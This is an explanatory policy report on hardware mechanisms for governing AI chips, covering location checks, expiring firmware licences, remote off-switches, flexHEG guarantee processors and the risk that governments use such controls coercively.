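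The June version would apply existing confidentiality rules for export-control information, which mainly restrict disclosure to the public. It would not require a judge to approve another agency's use of the record, or anyone to tell the owner about it. An owner could see the pings arriving but would not know who later looked up the result.

The list of forbidden countries can change. It covers countries under a US arms embargo and "any other country determined by the Secretary". The US could therefore add a country after quarrelling with its government, even if companies there had already bought thousands of chips. The Commerce Department would know which companies had the chips and could threaten to block their next orders, much as the Pentagon threatened Anthropic's business.

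Storing less data would make this harder. The operator could calculate whether a chip was in an allowed country, keep only "yes" or "no", and delete the measurements. Investigators would lose information about the routes smugglers use, but they could still inspect any site that failed the check.

### What else the connection could carry

The signed reply to a ping needs to contain only the signature. But the chip's firmware controls what the chip signs, so an update could add other information, such as the computing totals that O'Gara and colleagues discuss. If new firmware also accepted commands, somebody could use the connection to slow or stop the chip.

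Some supporters of location verification have also wanted ways to restrict how chips operate. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests that regulators might eventually lock chips remotely or restrict their capabilities in forbidden places. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the Senate's original bill would have had officials study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who sponsored the House bill, plans to introduce a stricter one in 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the system would check the licence before a chip could connect.

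Chipmakers already distribute firmware, so the danger of a hostile update exists even without pings. Pings would add regular contact with chips that owners might otherwise keep offline, and would put pressure on owners to install new firmware so that the chips keep passing their checks.

Owners could place a firewall between the chip and the internet that allowed only short messages to approved servers. Chipmakers could publish the firmware that handles pings so that outsiders could examine it. Each measure would make it difficult to secretly turn a location check into something else, though a government could still change the law to require more.

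### The security dispute and Nvidia's position

CSET prefers to put the signing function in firmware. Ordinary software would be cheaper but less secure, and new hardware would be the most secure but couldn't cover chips already in use. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, objects that using firmware would open a network path to the most sensitive part of the chip, and fears that pings would weaken the chip's trusted execution environment. The system would need between 39 and 500 landmark servers around the world, and attackers could overload them or slow the traffic.

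Supporters reply that Nvidia's chips already use this kind of connection for remote attestation. CAIS Action Fund adds that the location check would run separately from the customer's work and could not read it. According to The Decoder's summary of a Reuters report, software experts also think a chip's location can be verified without compromising its security.

The supporters have the better argument on this point. A trusted execution environment that performs remote attestation already has to answer requests from outside, so answering one more kind does not defeat its purpose, contrary to R Street's claim. A bug in firmware that every exported chip had to run would still affect a great many owners at once. The landmark servers are a more serious weakness, because an attacker who slowed the network could make thousands of legal chips fail their checks, although this would not make a smuggled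 chip look legal.

The objection about stolen location data is also strong. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy worries that hackers could use it to find chips in sensitive government and military systems. The exemption for chips in the United States would help, but the record would still include allied governments' chips abroad, and it would be a tempting target for hackers like Salt Typhoon.

Foreign customers may object even if the system is secure. John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law, told Marketplace that many buyers would rightly be uncomfortable with this level of surveillance, and that stricter controls give China more reason to develop its own technology (*Why would the US location track AI chips*, 2025). Supporters answer that reliable checks would let the United States sell more chips in countries where it now fears smuggling. The June version of the act asks Commerce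 to consider relaxing export rules but doesn't require it, so buyers would accept the tracking before knowing what they would get in return.

The industry has also questioned whether the technology works. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America, Foster said that Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop".

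In December 2025 Nvidia announced a similar tool, Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not discuss whether it could prevent smuggling. Because customers control the tool, its data would be poor evidence against them, so Fleet Intelligence doesn't prove that the Chip Security Act would work. But the industry will find it hard to argue that it can't locate chips now that Nvidia has built this tool.

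Nvidia, which Chinese officials have questioned about backdoors, accepts only monitoring that the customer agrees to. Its opposition to the act is therefore consistent with its offer of Fleet Intelligence. Customers can decline to use Fleet Intelligence, but under the act, a foreign buyer who refused every approved check could not legally get the chips.

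## Licences and remote off-switches for AI chips

A location check can show that a chip has gone to the wrong country, but it can't stop the chip from working there. An off-switch could, either through a command that somebody sends to the chip or through a permission that expires unless somebody renews it.

### Commands and expiring permissions

A shutdown command works only if it reaches the chip, and the owner of a smuggled chip can block it by keeping the chip off the internet and shielding the room against radio signals. If the chip instead needs a permission that expires, isolating it doesn't help the owner, because that also blocks the renewals. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, chooses expiring permissions for this reason and calls the design a deadman's switch, like the handle in a train cab that applies the brakes when the driver lets go.

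A regulator can therefore disable a chip by refusing to renew its permission. This works as surely as sending a shutdown command, except that the chip keeps running until its current permission runs out. The regulator doesn't need a live connection to the chip, or even to know where it is.

### How an offline licence works

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a simple version that a chipmaker could add to existing chips through a firmware update:

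1. The regulator writes a small file, the licence. It names one chip and gives a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the basic ticks of a processor. The regulator signs the file with its private key.
2. The owner loads the licence onto the chip. If the chip has no internet connection, the owner can email its ID number to the regulator and carry the licence in by hand.
3. The chip checks the signature against the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware. It also checks that the licence names this chip and has a higher number than any licence it has already used.
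4. The chip permanently records the licence number, adds the cycles to its allowance and starts work.
5. A counter falls with every cycle. At zero the chip halts, looks for another licence, and refuses to compute until it finds one.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. A chip running at 2 billion cycles a second would use them up in just under six days.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest that the meter could count energy, arithmetic operations or data transfers instead of cycles, and that counting several at once would make it harder to fool. Ansari describes a design from the research organisation RAND in which a chip without a licence slows to 1% of its normal performance instead of stopping, so a one-day job would take over three months. Intel already sells a similar service, On Demand, which requires customers to buy a licence to unlock certain functions of a processor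 they own.

The record of used licences is a weak point, because an owner who could erase it could reuse one licence forever. One defence is to burn a tiny fuse inside the chip for each licence, since nobody can restore a burnt fuse. But Petrie thinks a chip may have only tens or hundreds of fuses to spare. With 100 fuses and a working life of five years, each licence would have to last about 18 days, and a chip could keep running for that long after the regulator stopped renewing. Owners might also save up licences in case the regulator refuses new ones. To prevent this, the regulator could demand signed proof from the chip that it had used the old licences.

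In 2024 Petrie estimated that a chipmaker could have a rough version working in three months and deploy the system within a year. Nvidia's documentation for the H100 indicates that the chip already has the most important features, such as rejecting altered or outdated firmware. This version would not reliably withstand physical tampering by the chip's owner.

### Ten thousand switches on one chip

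Petrie's later design tries to solve that problem by spreading the check across the whole chip. The chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each does a simple but essential job, such as adding numbers or routing data, and won't do it without permission:

1. When the chip powers on, every block has an allowance of zero.
2. Each block generates a random number, which the owner passes to the licensing authority.
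3. If the authority approves, it signs the number and sends the signature back.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. At zero the block stops doing its job, and the chip's calculations go wrong.

Most of a block consists of the circuit that checks signatures, which takes about 9,000 logic gates of roughly four transistors each. Petrie therefore puts the total at under 40,000 transistors. The H100 has 80 billion, so the cost of 10,000 blocks would be

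10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors, and 400 million / 80 billion = 0.5% of the chip.

The number of blocks matters because bypassing each one risks breaking the useful circuits beside it. If an attacker has to alter all 10,000 blocks and has a 99.9% chance of altering each one without ruining the chip, the chance of success is 0.999<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 1 in 22,000. This assumes the attacker has to defeat each block separately. A mistake in the shared design could let an attacker bypass them all at once, so Petrie recommends putting several different kinds of block on each chip.

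Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough. Bank cards need extra circuitry to stop attackers from learning secrets by measuring power use, or from disrupting a check with a sudden change in voltage. Petrie's blocks hold no secret key to steal, but they would still need protection against disruption. The design also couldn't cover chips already in use, and a faulty block could stop an honest owner's chip.

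The security blocks are less "offline" than the firmware licence. An owner can store spare firmware licences, but a security block accepts only a signature on the number it has just generated. After a power cut, every chip in a data centre would need new signatures before it could resume work.

### Which controls exist today

Ansari's taxonomy sorts 20 ways of governing AI hardware by how close they are to use. Some appear in more than one category because a simple version is ready long before a secure one.

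| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Ready now | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, physical inspections, export controls, closing cloud accounts |
| Needs engineering but no basic research | Location checks in software, chip registries, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Needs research and development | Secure meters on chips, off-switches, remote disablement, licences that hardware enforces |
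| Speculative | Shared cryptographic control over training runs, built-in limits on connecting chips |

All the controls that can stop a chip after its sale are in the third row. Ansari also calls remote disablement politically speculative because countries that import chips would object to it.

How secure a switch must be depends on whom it has to stop, which helps reconcile Ansari's caution with Petrie's one-year estimate. A firmware licence might be enough to stop a reseller with no laboratory or a company that wants to avoid a fee. A state could edit a chip's circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips would be very expensive, and Ansari thinks a state would more likely plant a flaw during design or manufacture. He therefore recommends making tampering detectable rather than impossible. That would suit a treaty under which inspectors visit declared data centres, but it would be much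 less effective against smugglers, whose chips the inspectors would have to find first.

### What an off-switch could do for safety

The simplest use of these controls is against theft and smuggling. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes chips that lock themselves in unauthorised places and regularly prove to a trusted authority that nobody has tampered with them. The proposal is meant to reduce the number of working smuggled chips, not to replace export controls. If chips needed renewable licences to run, an inspector who found some missing from a data centre could have the renewals for those chips stopped.

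A regulator could also withhold licences more widely if researchers discovered that a common way of training AI was dangerous. Within its own borders, a government can more easily order the company to stop. *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026) describes a US proposal that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model slowed or shut down if it cost at least $100 million to train, with fines of up to $20 million a day. A switch in the chip would matter mainly when the operator is abroad, unknown or willing to defy the order.

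The most ambitious use is an international halt to large training runs. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes an agreement under which countries would gather their AI chips into monitored data centres and ban training above a certain size, while still letting people run existing models. If the countries didn't trust the monitoring, they might as a last resort power off their chips and let inspectors from rival countries confirm it, though everyone would then lose the use of existing models too.

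Jointly issued licences could make such a shutdown easier to maintain, but a licence that counts clock cycles still can't distinguish training a new model from answering questions with an old one. Petrie suggests that later licences might cover only approved models or tasks, but that would require much more complicated hardware. Barnett notes that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few, so a halt that came after someone had trained a dangerous model would have to cover even very small groups of chips.

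Slowing a chip is a milder alternative. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated an Nvidia A100 and restricted different parts of its memory system. Language models first read the prompt and then write the reply. Cutting the chip's shared fast memory to an eighth reduced reading performance by up to 80% but barely affected writing. Making the same memory eight times slower to respond reduced writing performance by 80% and barely affected reading. The changes took effect within 80,000 clock cycles, well under a millisecond, and needed little extra circuitry. Ma and Forzani leave open who should be allowed to trigger the slowdown.

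### How a refused renewal becomes pressure

A licensing authority has power over every chip owner that depends on it. *Resourced Authority* (2026) calls the signing key "the locus of governance authority". A government that controlled the key could use it in disputes unrelated to safety.

Suppose a country runs its hospitals, banks and ministries on 100,000 imported chips whose licences must be renewed every week. If the exporting government wants a trade concession, it can apply pressure without disabling any chips, because the licences will soon expire anyway. Ansari points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency, a common model for AI treaties, works with the consent of its members and can't switch off their nuclear plants.

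Licences would also allow precise targeting, since each one names a single chip. A government could delay renewals for one company while approving its competitors. Established AI companies might persuade a regulator to make licences hard for newcomers or universities to get. A government could also put pressure on political opponents, who probably own no AI chips, through the cloud companies they use. A company that hosts an opposition newspaper might drop it to keep the licences for its own chips. Petrie suggests that regulators might ask applicants for each chip's owner, location and purpose, which could help the government choose targets.

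Refusing to renew a licence is also harder to challenge than ordering a shutdown, because a late renewal may look like a backlog. Even if the owner sues, the courts might be too slow. It took four weeks for a judge to block the US government's measures against Anthropic, and with weekly licences the company's chips would have stopped long before that. Throttling could also go unrecognised, because an owner whose chips run 10% slower might blame the software or the cooling.

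Longer licences would reduce this pressure, because a country with six months left has time to negotiate, go to court or look for other chips. How much they would weaken safety oversight depends on what the licences are for. A six-month licence would still deprive a thief of at least 90% of a chip's five-year working life, but it would be useless for stopping a dangerous training run within a week. A government that says it only wants to deter smuggling therefore has little reason to insist on short licences.

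### When a chip loses contact

Designers also have to decide what a chip should do if it can't reach the licensing authority. If it keeps working, a smuggler can defeat the control by unplugging the network cable. Making it stop prevents this, but honest owners then lose the use of their chips when a broken cable, a cyberattack on the licensing service or a war cuts the connection.

Petrie proposes making each licence last several days and arranging other routes for renewals, such as satellite links or couriers. These measures would cover most network failures, but they wouldn't help if somebody destroyed every copy of the signing key. In the security-block design, the matching public key is built permanently into the chip, so losing the signing key would permanently disable every chip that relied on it. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, which protects against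 loss but creates more copies that could be stolen.

The right choice depends on what the chip does. A chip in a hospital scanner should keep working, because stopping it may harm a patient and because nobody can train a leading AI model on it. High-end AI chips for data centres were less than 0.00025% of all chips made in 2023, according to O'Gara and colleagues, so a law could apply to them alone. Hospitals may still depend on software that runs in those data centres. Reducing the chips' performance would be a reasonable compromise, though RAND's 1% is probably too low to keep that software usable.

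### China's accusation and Nvidia's reply

In 2025 the Chinese government accused Nvidia of having already built such a switch into the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia made for China to comply with US export rules. The US government had stopped sales of the chip in April and allowed them again in July after lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. At the end of July China's internet regulator summoned the company. Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, quotes the regulator as saying that US AI experts had "revealed that Nvidia's computing chips have location tracking" and that the technology could be shut down remotely.

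The regulator didn't name the experts or publish any evidence. In a discussion on Schneier's blog of how such a switch could work, one reader pointed out that a chip which needs regular "stay alive" signals would be easy to notice. A Chinese laboratory could isolate an H20 and wait to see whether it stopped. Ruling out a hidden command is much harder, because the trigger might be a particular pattern in ordinary data. The accusation was unproven, but the fear was understandable, since members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act in May.

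Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, replied in August with the post "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." He denied that the company's chips had any such functions and argued that they never should. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* observes that he seemed to be addressing American lawmakers at least as much as the Chinese regulator. Reber cited the Clipper chip and recalled how governments and companies hurried to fix the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown, arguing that it would be perverse to create new flaws on purpose. He accepted phone features such as remote wiping because they are optional and the user controls them, but compared a hardware kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

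Since then, Nvidia has moved closer to both kinds of control. In September 2026 it launched Sentry, a system that can isolate a misbehaving AI agent within milliseconds (Lacsina, in *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue*). Sentry stops a program rather than the chip, so it doesn't contradict the 2025 post, even though the headline calls it a kill switch.

The second change is harder to reconcile with the post. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for checking the identity and location of chips. The tool had been optional, and it already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Yildirim (2026), in *Nvidia Tightens Security Ahead of Jensen Huang's Hearings*, reports that the announcement came days before Huang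 was due to testify to the Senate about export controls. The press had reported that at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China.

Nvidia rejected controls "without user knowledge and consent". The neoclouds know about Fleet Intelligence, which is a control but not an off-switch, and they must now consent to it to remain ordinary Nvidia customers.

### Whether every off-switch is a single point of failure

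Nvidia's main technical argument against kill switches is that they "create single points of failure". This argument is most convincing for a switch triggered by a command, because a hacker who stole the command key could shut down every chip that accepted it.

With licences, someone who steals a licensing key can keep smuggled chips running but can't use the key to switch anyone's chip off. To do that, a hacker would have to keep renewals from reaching the chips until their licences ran out. Petrie also proposes different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft or loss would affect only part of the supply. Nvidia's post doesn't discuss expiring licences, and its argument about hackers is considerably weaker against them.

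It is stronger when the danger comes from whoever runs the licensing authority. Petrie's 10,000 blocks make it hard for an owner to cheat, but they don't protect an owner from unfair treatment by the authority, because every block needs that authority's signature. Dividing the signing power among several countries might help, though it has its own problems.

Nvidia could already disable its chips through a firmware update, but an owner can usually decline the update and keep using the chip. Licences remove that choice, which seems a better objection to them than the risk of single points of failure.

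Some off-switches would meet Nvidia's own standard of knowledge and consent. A data centre could hold the licensing key for its chips and stop renewing the licences of any that were stolen. No government would need a copy of the key, and the owner could turn the licensing system off. This would work well against theft, but it would not stop an owner from secretly selling the chips to a smuggler or using them for a forbidden training run, because that owner would keep renewing the licences.

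A switch used against such an owner has to work even when the owner objects. The buyer can agree to it in advance, as Intel's customers do, but Intel's customers can choose another processor if they dislike the terms. Buyers of the most advanced AI chips have far fewer alternatives. A country that accepted expiring licences because it had no other way to get the chips would know what it had agreed to, but it would have had little choice.

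## Chips that enforce rules without reporting to a government

A licensing authority has so much power over an AI chip partly because the chip can't check whether its owner is following the rules. If it could, nobody would have to monitor the chip or approve its use every week. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a chip that could do this. The paper is the first part of a three-part study for ARIA, a British government agency that funds research.

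Petrie and colleagues argue that rival states might agree to limit dangerous AI training if each knew that the others were doing the same, but none wants foreign inspectors reading its code. A neutral inspector could look at everything and report only whether each side had complied. Since the major powers would struggle to agree on one, Petrie and colleagues want the hardware to do the inspecting.

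### The enclosure and the guarantee processor

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, consists mainly of a sealed enclosure around the AI chip and its memory, and a small auxiliary processor inside it called the guarantee processor. This processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read all data passing in either direction. It can also encrypt data, sign statements about what the chip has done and, if its firmware is programmed to do so, block a computation.

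If somebody breaks into the enclosure, sensors trigger a mechanism that erases the chip's secret keys and can also disable the chip permanently, for example by blowing many microscopic fuses. Remote control of this mechanism would be dangerous, so the design keeps it separate from the guarantee processor and gives it no remote trigger. The design and code would be public so each country could search them for backdoors.

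How much power this gives a government depends on the firmware. Some owners might use the guarantee processor only to prove things about their own work, and could decline to prove anything. An owner could also lock the chips to a rule for a fixed time, with no way to cancel it. In the strictest version, other people write the rules and the chip blocks any work that would break them.

### Proving that a model stayed under a limit

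Suppose that a treaty limits training runs to 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and a developer wants to show that a new model complies. The technical part of the study, Petrie and Aarne (2025), *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describes how thousands of chips could keep count together:

1. The developer turns every chip off and on again to clear its memory. Each guarantee processor picks a new session number and sets its count to zero.
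2. While a chip works, its guarantee processor counts the operations.
3. When the chip sends results to another chip, the guarantee processor attaches a log of every chip that contributed to them and how many operations each had done.
4. The guarantee processor at the other end merges this log with its own, keeping the higher figure for each chip.
5. When training ends, a guarantee processor adds up the log and signs a certificate saying that the model took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.
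6. The verifier checks the signature. The certificate doesn't include the exact total, the code or the training data.

The log records each chip's operations separately to avoid double counting. If chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends it back, a single running total would come back from B as 3,000. Adding that to A's 2,000 would give 5,000. The log instead shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, for a correct total of 3,000. A log for a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, very little compared with the data the chips already send one another.

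A developer could try to cheat by training half a model in secret and loading it as "training data". The guarantee processor therefore records the size and fingerprint of any outside data. Either an auditor confirms that the data is genuine, or the system accepts only data whose fingerprint is already, say, three months old. With that delay, reaching 10<sup>27</sup> operations in permitted steps would take about two and a half years.

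Even yes-or-no certificates can reveal the approximate figure if the verifier can keep asking about new thresholds. Each answer can halve the range in which the true figure lies, so ten answers could narrow it about a thousandfold. A treaty would need to fix the thresholds in advance.

The certificate also covers only one model. To prove that it hasn't secretly trained a bigger one, the developer has to account for all the work its chips could have done, and the verifier has to know how many chips there are. The most useful claims therefore depend on some kind of chip register, which a government could misuse even if it never learned what the chips were computing.

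### Dalrymple's original idea

David Dalrymple, who devised flexHEGs and co-wrote the first part of the study, had hoped to avoid a registry. An early memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), proposed that chips could check compliance locally, without registries, location checks or human inspections.

In a February 2025 talk, Dalrymple (*flexHEG*, 2025) proposed dividing control of the chip between its owner and a governing authority. The owner could be sure that nobody was secretly reading or altering the data on it, whatever firmware was installed later. The authority could prevent certain computations, but only under published rules and without any "secret lever" for shutting an owner down.

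The device could also work behind a data diode, a physical link that carries data in only one direction, so the chip could receive new rules but send nothing back. Even a location check could work this way, using signed signals from satellites.

Dalrymple also wanted rules that could permanently restrict later rules, so that today's rule-makers could prevent their successors from ever ordering the chips to spy on their owners. With every other remote channel, somebody can add new powers through an update. Under such a restriction, a state could coerce everyone who holds a signing key and still get no report from the chips.

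### What the later design gave up

Two months later, Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, concluded that this version was probably infeasible, at least at first. They gave up three of the original promises but kept the public design and the updates, and the chip still doesn't need to contact anyone for its basic functions.

If no information leaves the device, the chip has to enforce rules by itself, but it can't detect its owner's intentions. Looking for flaws in a computer system, for example, involves the same calculations whether the owner plans to repair them or exploit them. Nobody can yet define a "safe" model precisely enough for a program to recognise one when its developer is trying to cheat, either. Authorities will therefore need some information from owners, even if it is only a certificate.

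Chips could enforce rules without anyone knowing where they are only if their software and tamper protection were almost flawless. Petrie and colleagues think nobody could justify trusting a technology that much before it had been widely used. Inspectors would have to examine at least some of the early devices, so somebody would need a list of owners and addresses.

**A chip's current rules can forbid its later use for spying.** Engineers would have to define terms such as "backdoor" and "phoning home" in a formal language and enforce the definitions with a layer of firmware that nobody could ever change, so any mistake in that layer would be permanent. A later rule could get around a ban on sending data by making the chip stop unless its owner delivered the logs by hand. Even if engineers solved these problems, the governments in charge might not want to limit their own powers.

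As a fallback, Petrie and colleagues suggest using the chips only for verification, perhaps with binding commitments, and never forcing an update. Owners could then reject firmware that required more information from them, but they could also reject a fix for a security flaw. A government could still pass a law requiring owners to install the update or produce a certificate, so this approach protects them much better against secret changes than against compelled access.

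### Who can change the rules

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the third part of the study, proposes that a group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, decide which rules the chips would enforce. The factory would store the approvers' public keys in every guarantee processor, which would accept a new set of rules only if every approver had signed it.

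Each version of the firmware would expire, perhaps after three months, and the chip would lock if its owner hadn't installed a newer one. Otherwise owners could avoid a new rule by never updating.

The expiry date creates the same danger as an offline licence, because every chip stops if the approvers fail to agree on the next version. Any approver could demand concessions in return for signing. A state that had secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips could do more damage, since its refusal to sign would disable only other countries' chips.

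Aarne and Petrie's main remedy is to require every approver to sign new rules but let a majority, or even a single approver, extend the current ones. But if one signature is enough for an extension, a state could publicly approve a stricter rule and secretly extend the old one for its own data centres.

Requiring a majority makes that harder. With only three approvers, however, two could threaten to withhold an extension unless the third gave in. Chips could use remote attestation to prove which version they were running, though a state might claim that some of its chips had been lost in transit. Each approver could instead keep its signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbered everything it signed and refused to approve two conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details of that idea to later research.

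Aarne and Petrie also consider a baseline ruleset, a limited mode that a chip would fall back on when its firmware expired. It might allow small groups of chips to run anything, and larger groups to run models that the approvers had already accepted as safe. They compare it to a bill of rights. It would make a blocked renewal far less damaging, since hospitals and banks could keep using approved models. But if one of those models later proved dangerous, nobody could reliably withdraw the permission.

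There is a similar conflict over how long each version should last. Dalrymple wanted updates as often as every ten minutes, so that governments could respond to an AI emergency. With a three-month expiry date, an unwilling owner could ignore an emergency rule for up to three months. Shorter periods would reduce that delay but, as with licences, give more power to a state that refused to sign.

### An example with five approvers

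Suppose there are five approvers, and a coercer has a 0.1 chance of making any one of them give in. For now, assume these chances are independent. If *k* signatures are needed, the coercer must get *k* approvers to give in to force through an abusive rule, or 6 − *k* to block a necessary update.

The chance that at least three of the five give in is

10 × 0.1<sup>3</sup> × 0.9<sup>2</sup> + 5 × 0.1<sup>4</sup> × 0.9 + 0.1<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.0086, or about 0.9%.

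The same method gives the other figures:

| Signatures needed | Chance of forcing a bad rule | Chance of blocking an update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Aarne and Petrie's separate threshold for extensions helps because no single threshold protects well against both forced rules and forced shutdowns. If new rules need five signatures and extensions need three, the chance of a forced rule is 0.001% and the chance of a forced shutdown is 0.9%. However, a coercer still has a 41% chance of blocking a new safety rule.

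These figures are too optimistic if one government can give orders to several approvers. Suppose three of the five are a chipmaker, a cloud company and a regulator in the same country, and there is a 0.1 chance that their government orders all three to cooperate with the coercer and they obey. The other two are still independent.

With a threshold of three, the chances of a forced rule and of a blocked update are now each 10%, about twelve times as high as before. If all five must sign, a forced rule needs the government and both of the other approvers, which has a chance of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%, a hundred times the earlier figure. The chance of a blocked update falls to 27%, because there are only three independent decisions. If one government controlled all five approvers, every figure in the table would be 10%.

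The number of signatures therefore matters less than the number of governments that would have to agree. Aarne and Petrie suggest choosing states as approvers, which is better than choosing companies from one country, although allied states may also act together. Rival states are harder to coerce as a group, but the example leaves out that they are also more likely to block one another without any coercion.

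Dalrymple also wants a quorum of approvers to be able to change the list of approvers, so that a system run by one or a few countries could later admit others. A quorum could also use this power to remove approvers, so changing the list should probably require every approver's signature, even if ordinary updates don't.

### Technical safeguards and promises

O'Gara and colleagues recommend several protections against government misuse of such mechanisms. Most of them combine something engineers can build with something a government has to promise:

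| Safeguard | What engineers can build | What governments or companies must promise |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | Leave the mechanism out of gaming chips and other low-risk hardware | Not to extend it later, and to use it only against the gravest risks |
| Consent | Send a report only if the owner approves | Not to punish owners who refuse |
| Local enforcement | Block a forbidden computation without reporting it | To forbid only what is dangerous |
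| Open source | Let outsiders study the mechanism | To make chips that match the published design |
| International approval | Reject updates that lack enough signatures | To keep the approvers independent of one another |

O'Gara and colleagues also want laws that define what officials may see and do, review by judges, protection for whistleblowers, and a reassessment of the rules at least once a year. These safeguards depend on the government keeping its word, because it can break them without defeating any cryptography.

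Consent is probably the weakest of the safeguards when officials pressure the owner. The chip can require the owner to press a button, but it can't detect whether an official has threatened to close the owner's business. Local enforcement protects privacy much better, because there is no report for a government to demand, but it also gives the most power to whoever writes the rules.

Chipmakers want to protect their trade secrets, so O'Gara and colleagues suggest open-sourcing only the mechanism. A backdoor could still be hidden in the rest of the chip, which outsiders couldn't examine.

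### Prototypes and funding

The 2024 memo predicted "compelling prototypes" by the end of 2025. Petrie and Aarne mention one existing prototype, which monitors a chip's power use, only one of the many measurements a guarantee processor would need. They estimated that developing a working version could cost $10 million to $100 million. If it fitted easily into existing servers, for example by replacing the network card, deployment might take two to four years. In late 2026 no company was known to sell a complete flexHEG.

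Some research in 2026 has moved outside the chip, to monitoring the traffic that enters and leaves it. Examples are *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) and MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026). MIRI discusses network taps, devices that could be added to existing data centres to intercept this traffic. The taps would have to catch almost all of it to be effective. The method in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* provides raw evidence of how chips were used, but it doesn't determine whether that use broke a rule, and it can't find chips that a country never declared.

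Other projects are developing related technology to protect owners from outsiders. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes buildings that use data diodes and mathematically checked software to stop foreign states from stealing AI models, and describes them as possible with proven technology. The US Department of Defense's *Secure Edge* (2025) presents a prototype, led by the defence company Northrop Grumman, that adds a security component to Nvidia chips. The component checks that the chip is in a safe environment before letting it process critical information. Neither project aims to enforce a treaty, but both fit Petrie and colleagues' prediction that demand for better security would pay for many of the parts a flexHEG would need.

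Some funding is also available for privacy-protecting designs. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, a call for research proposals, strongly favours local or decentralised checks. It gives the example of an export-control mechanism that reveals which country a chip is in but not its exact location. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* makes the same commercial argument as supporters of location checks, that reliable verification would allow wider chip exports.

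### Trust in the factory and the enclosure

Publishing a design doesn't prove that the factory followed it. Aarne and Petrie propose putting international observers in the factories, distributing finished devices at random and testing about one in a thousand very thoroughly. If a state had tampered with 1,000 devices, this would catch at least one of them with a probability of

1 − 0.999<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 63%.

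For ten devices, the chance is only 1%. That may be good enough against large-scale secret training, which needs many chips, but a thief might need just one compromised device to copy a powerful model.

Petrie and Aarne suggest instead installing three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and letting the majority decide. A flaw hidden in one processor would then do little harm, unless the manufacturers colluded or one government could give orders to two of them.

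Existing hardware is far from meeting this standard. The security firm CENSUS tested the confidential-computing features of Nvidia's H100 and Intel's processors, both of which already provide attestation. The basic checks worked, but they relied on firmware that outsiders couldn't verify and on signatures that concentrated trust in the manufacturers. A rival country would have to assume that Washington could pressure both companies.

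The enclosure is another weak point. Petrie and Aarne think that state attackers can probably break into the best enclosures available today, though nobody outside government knows what this would cost per device. AI chips produce up to 1,200 watts of heat, which the enclosure has to let out without giving an attacker a way in. O'Gara and colleagues add that even if false alarms were rare for any one chip, they could disrupt training in a cluster of thousands.

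Verification needs less protection against tampering than enforcement does. If an owner only wants to prove what the chips have done, it may be enough that an inspector can tell if somebody has opened a seal. A chip that enforces rules has to disable itself before an attacker can remove the controls.

### When the rules themselves are coercive

A perfectly secure flexHEG would enforce an unjust rule just as reliably as a good one. If the approvers all disliked AI models that answered questions about their human rights records, they could agree to ban those models. The chips wouldn't report anyone, but people in every country would lose access to them.

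Aarne and Petrie are more worried about rules aimed at a particular country. Under majority voting, several states could slow down a type of chip used mainly by a rival. If every approver had to sign, any country with a veto could block such a rule. But smaller countries might have to share a veto, and a government could still vote for rules that harmed its own citizens. A baseline ruleset would help by preventing anyone from banning small models everywhere.

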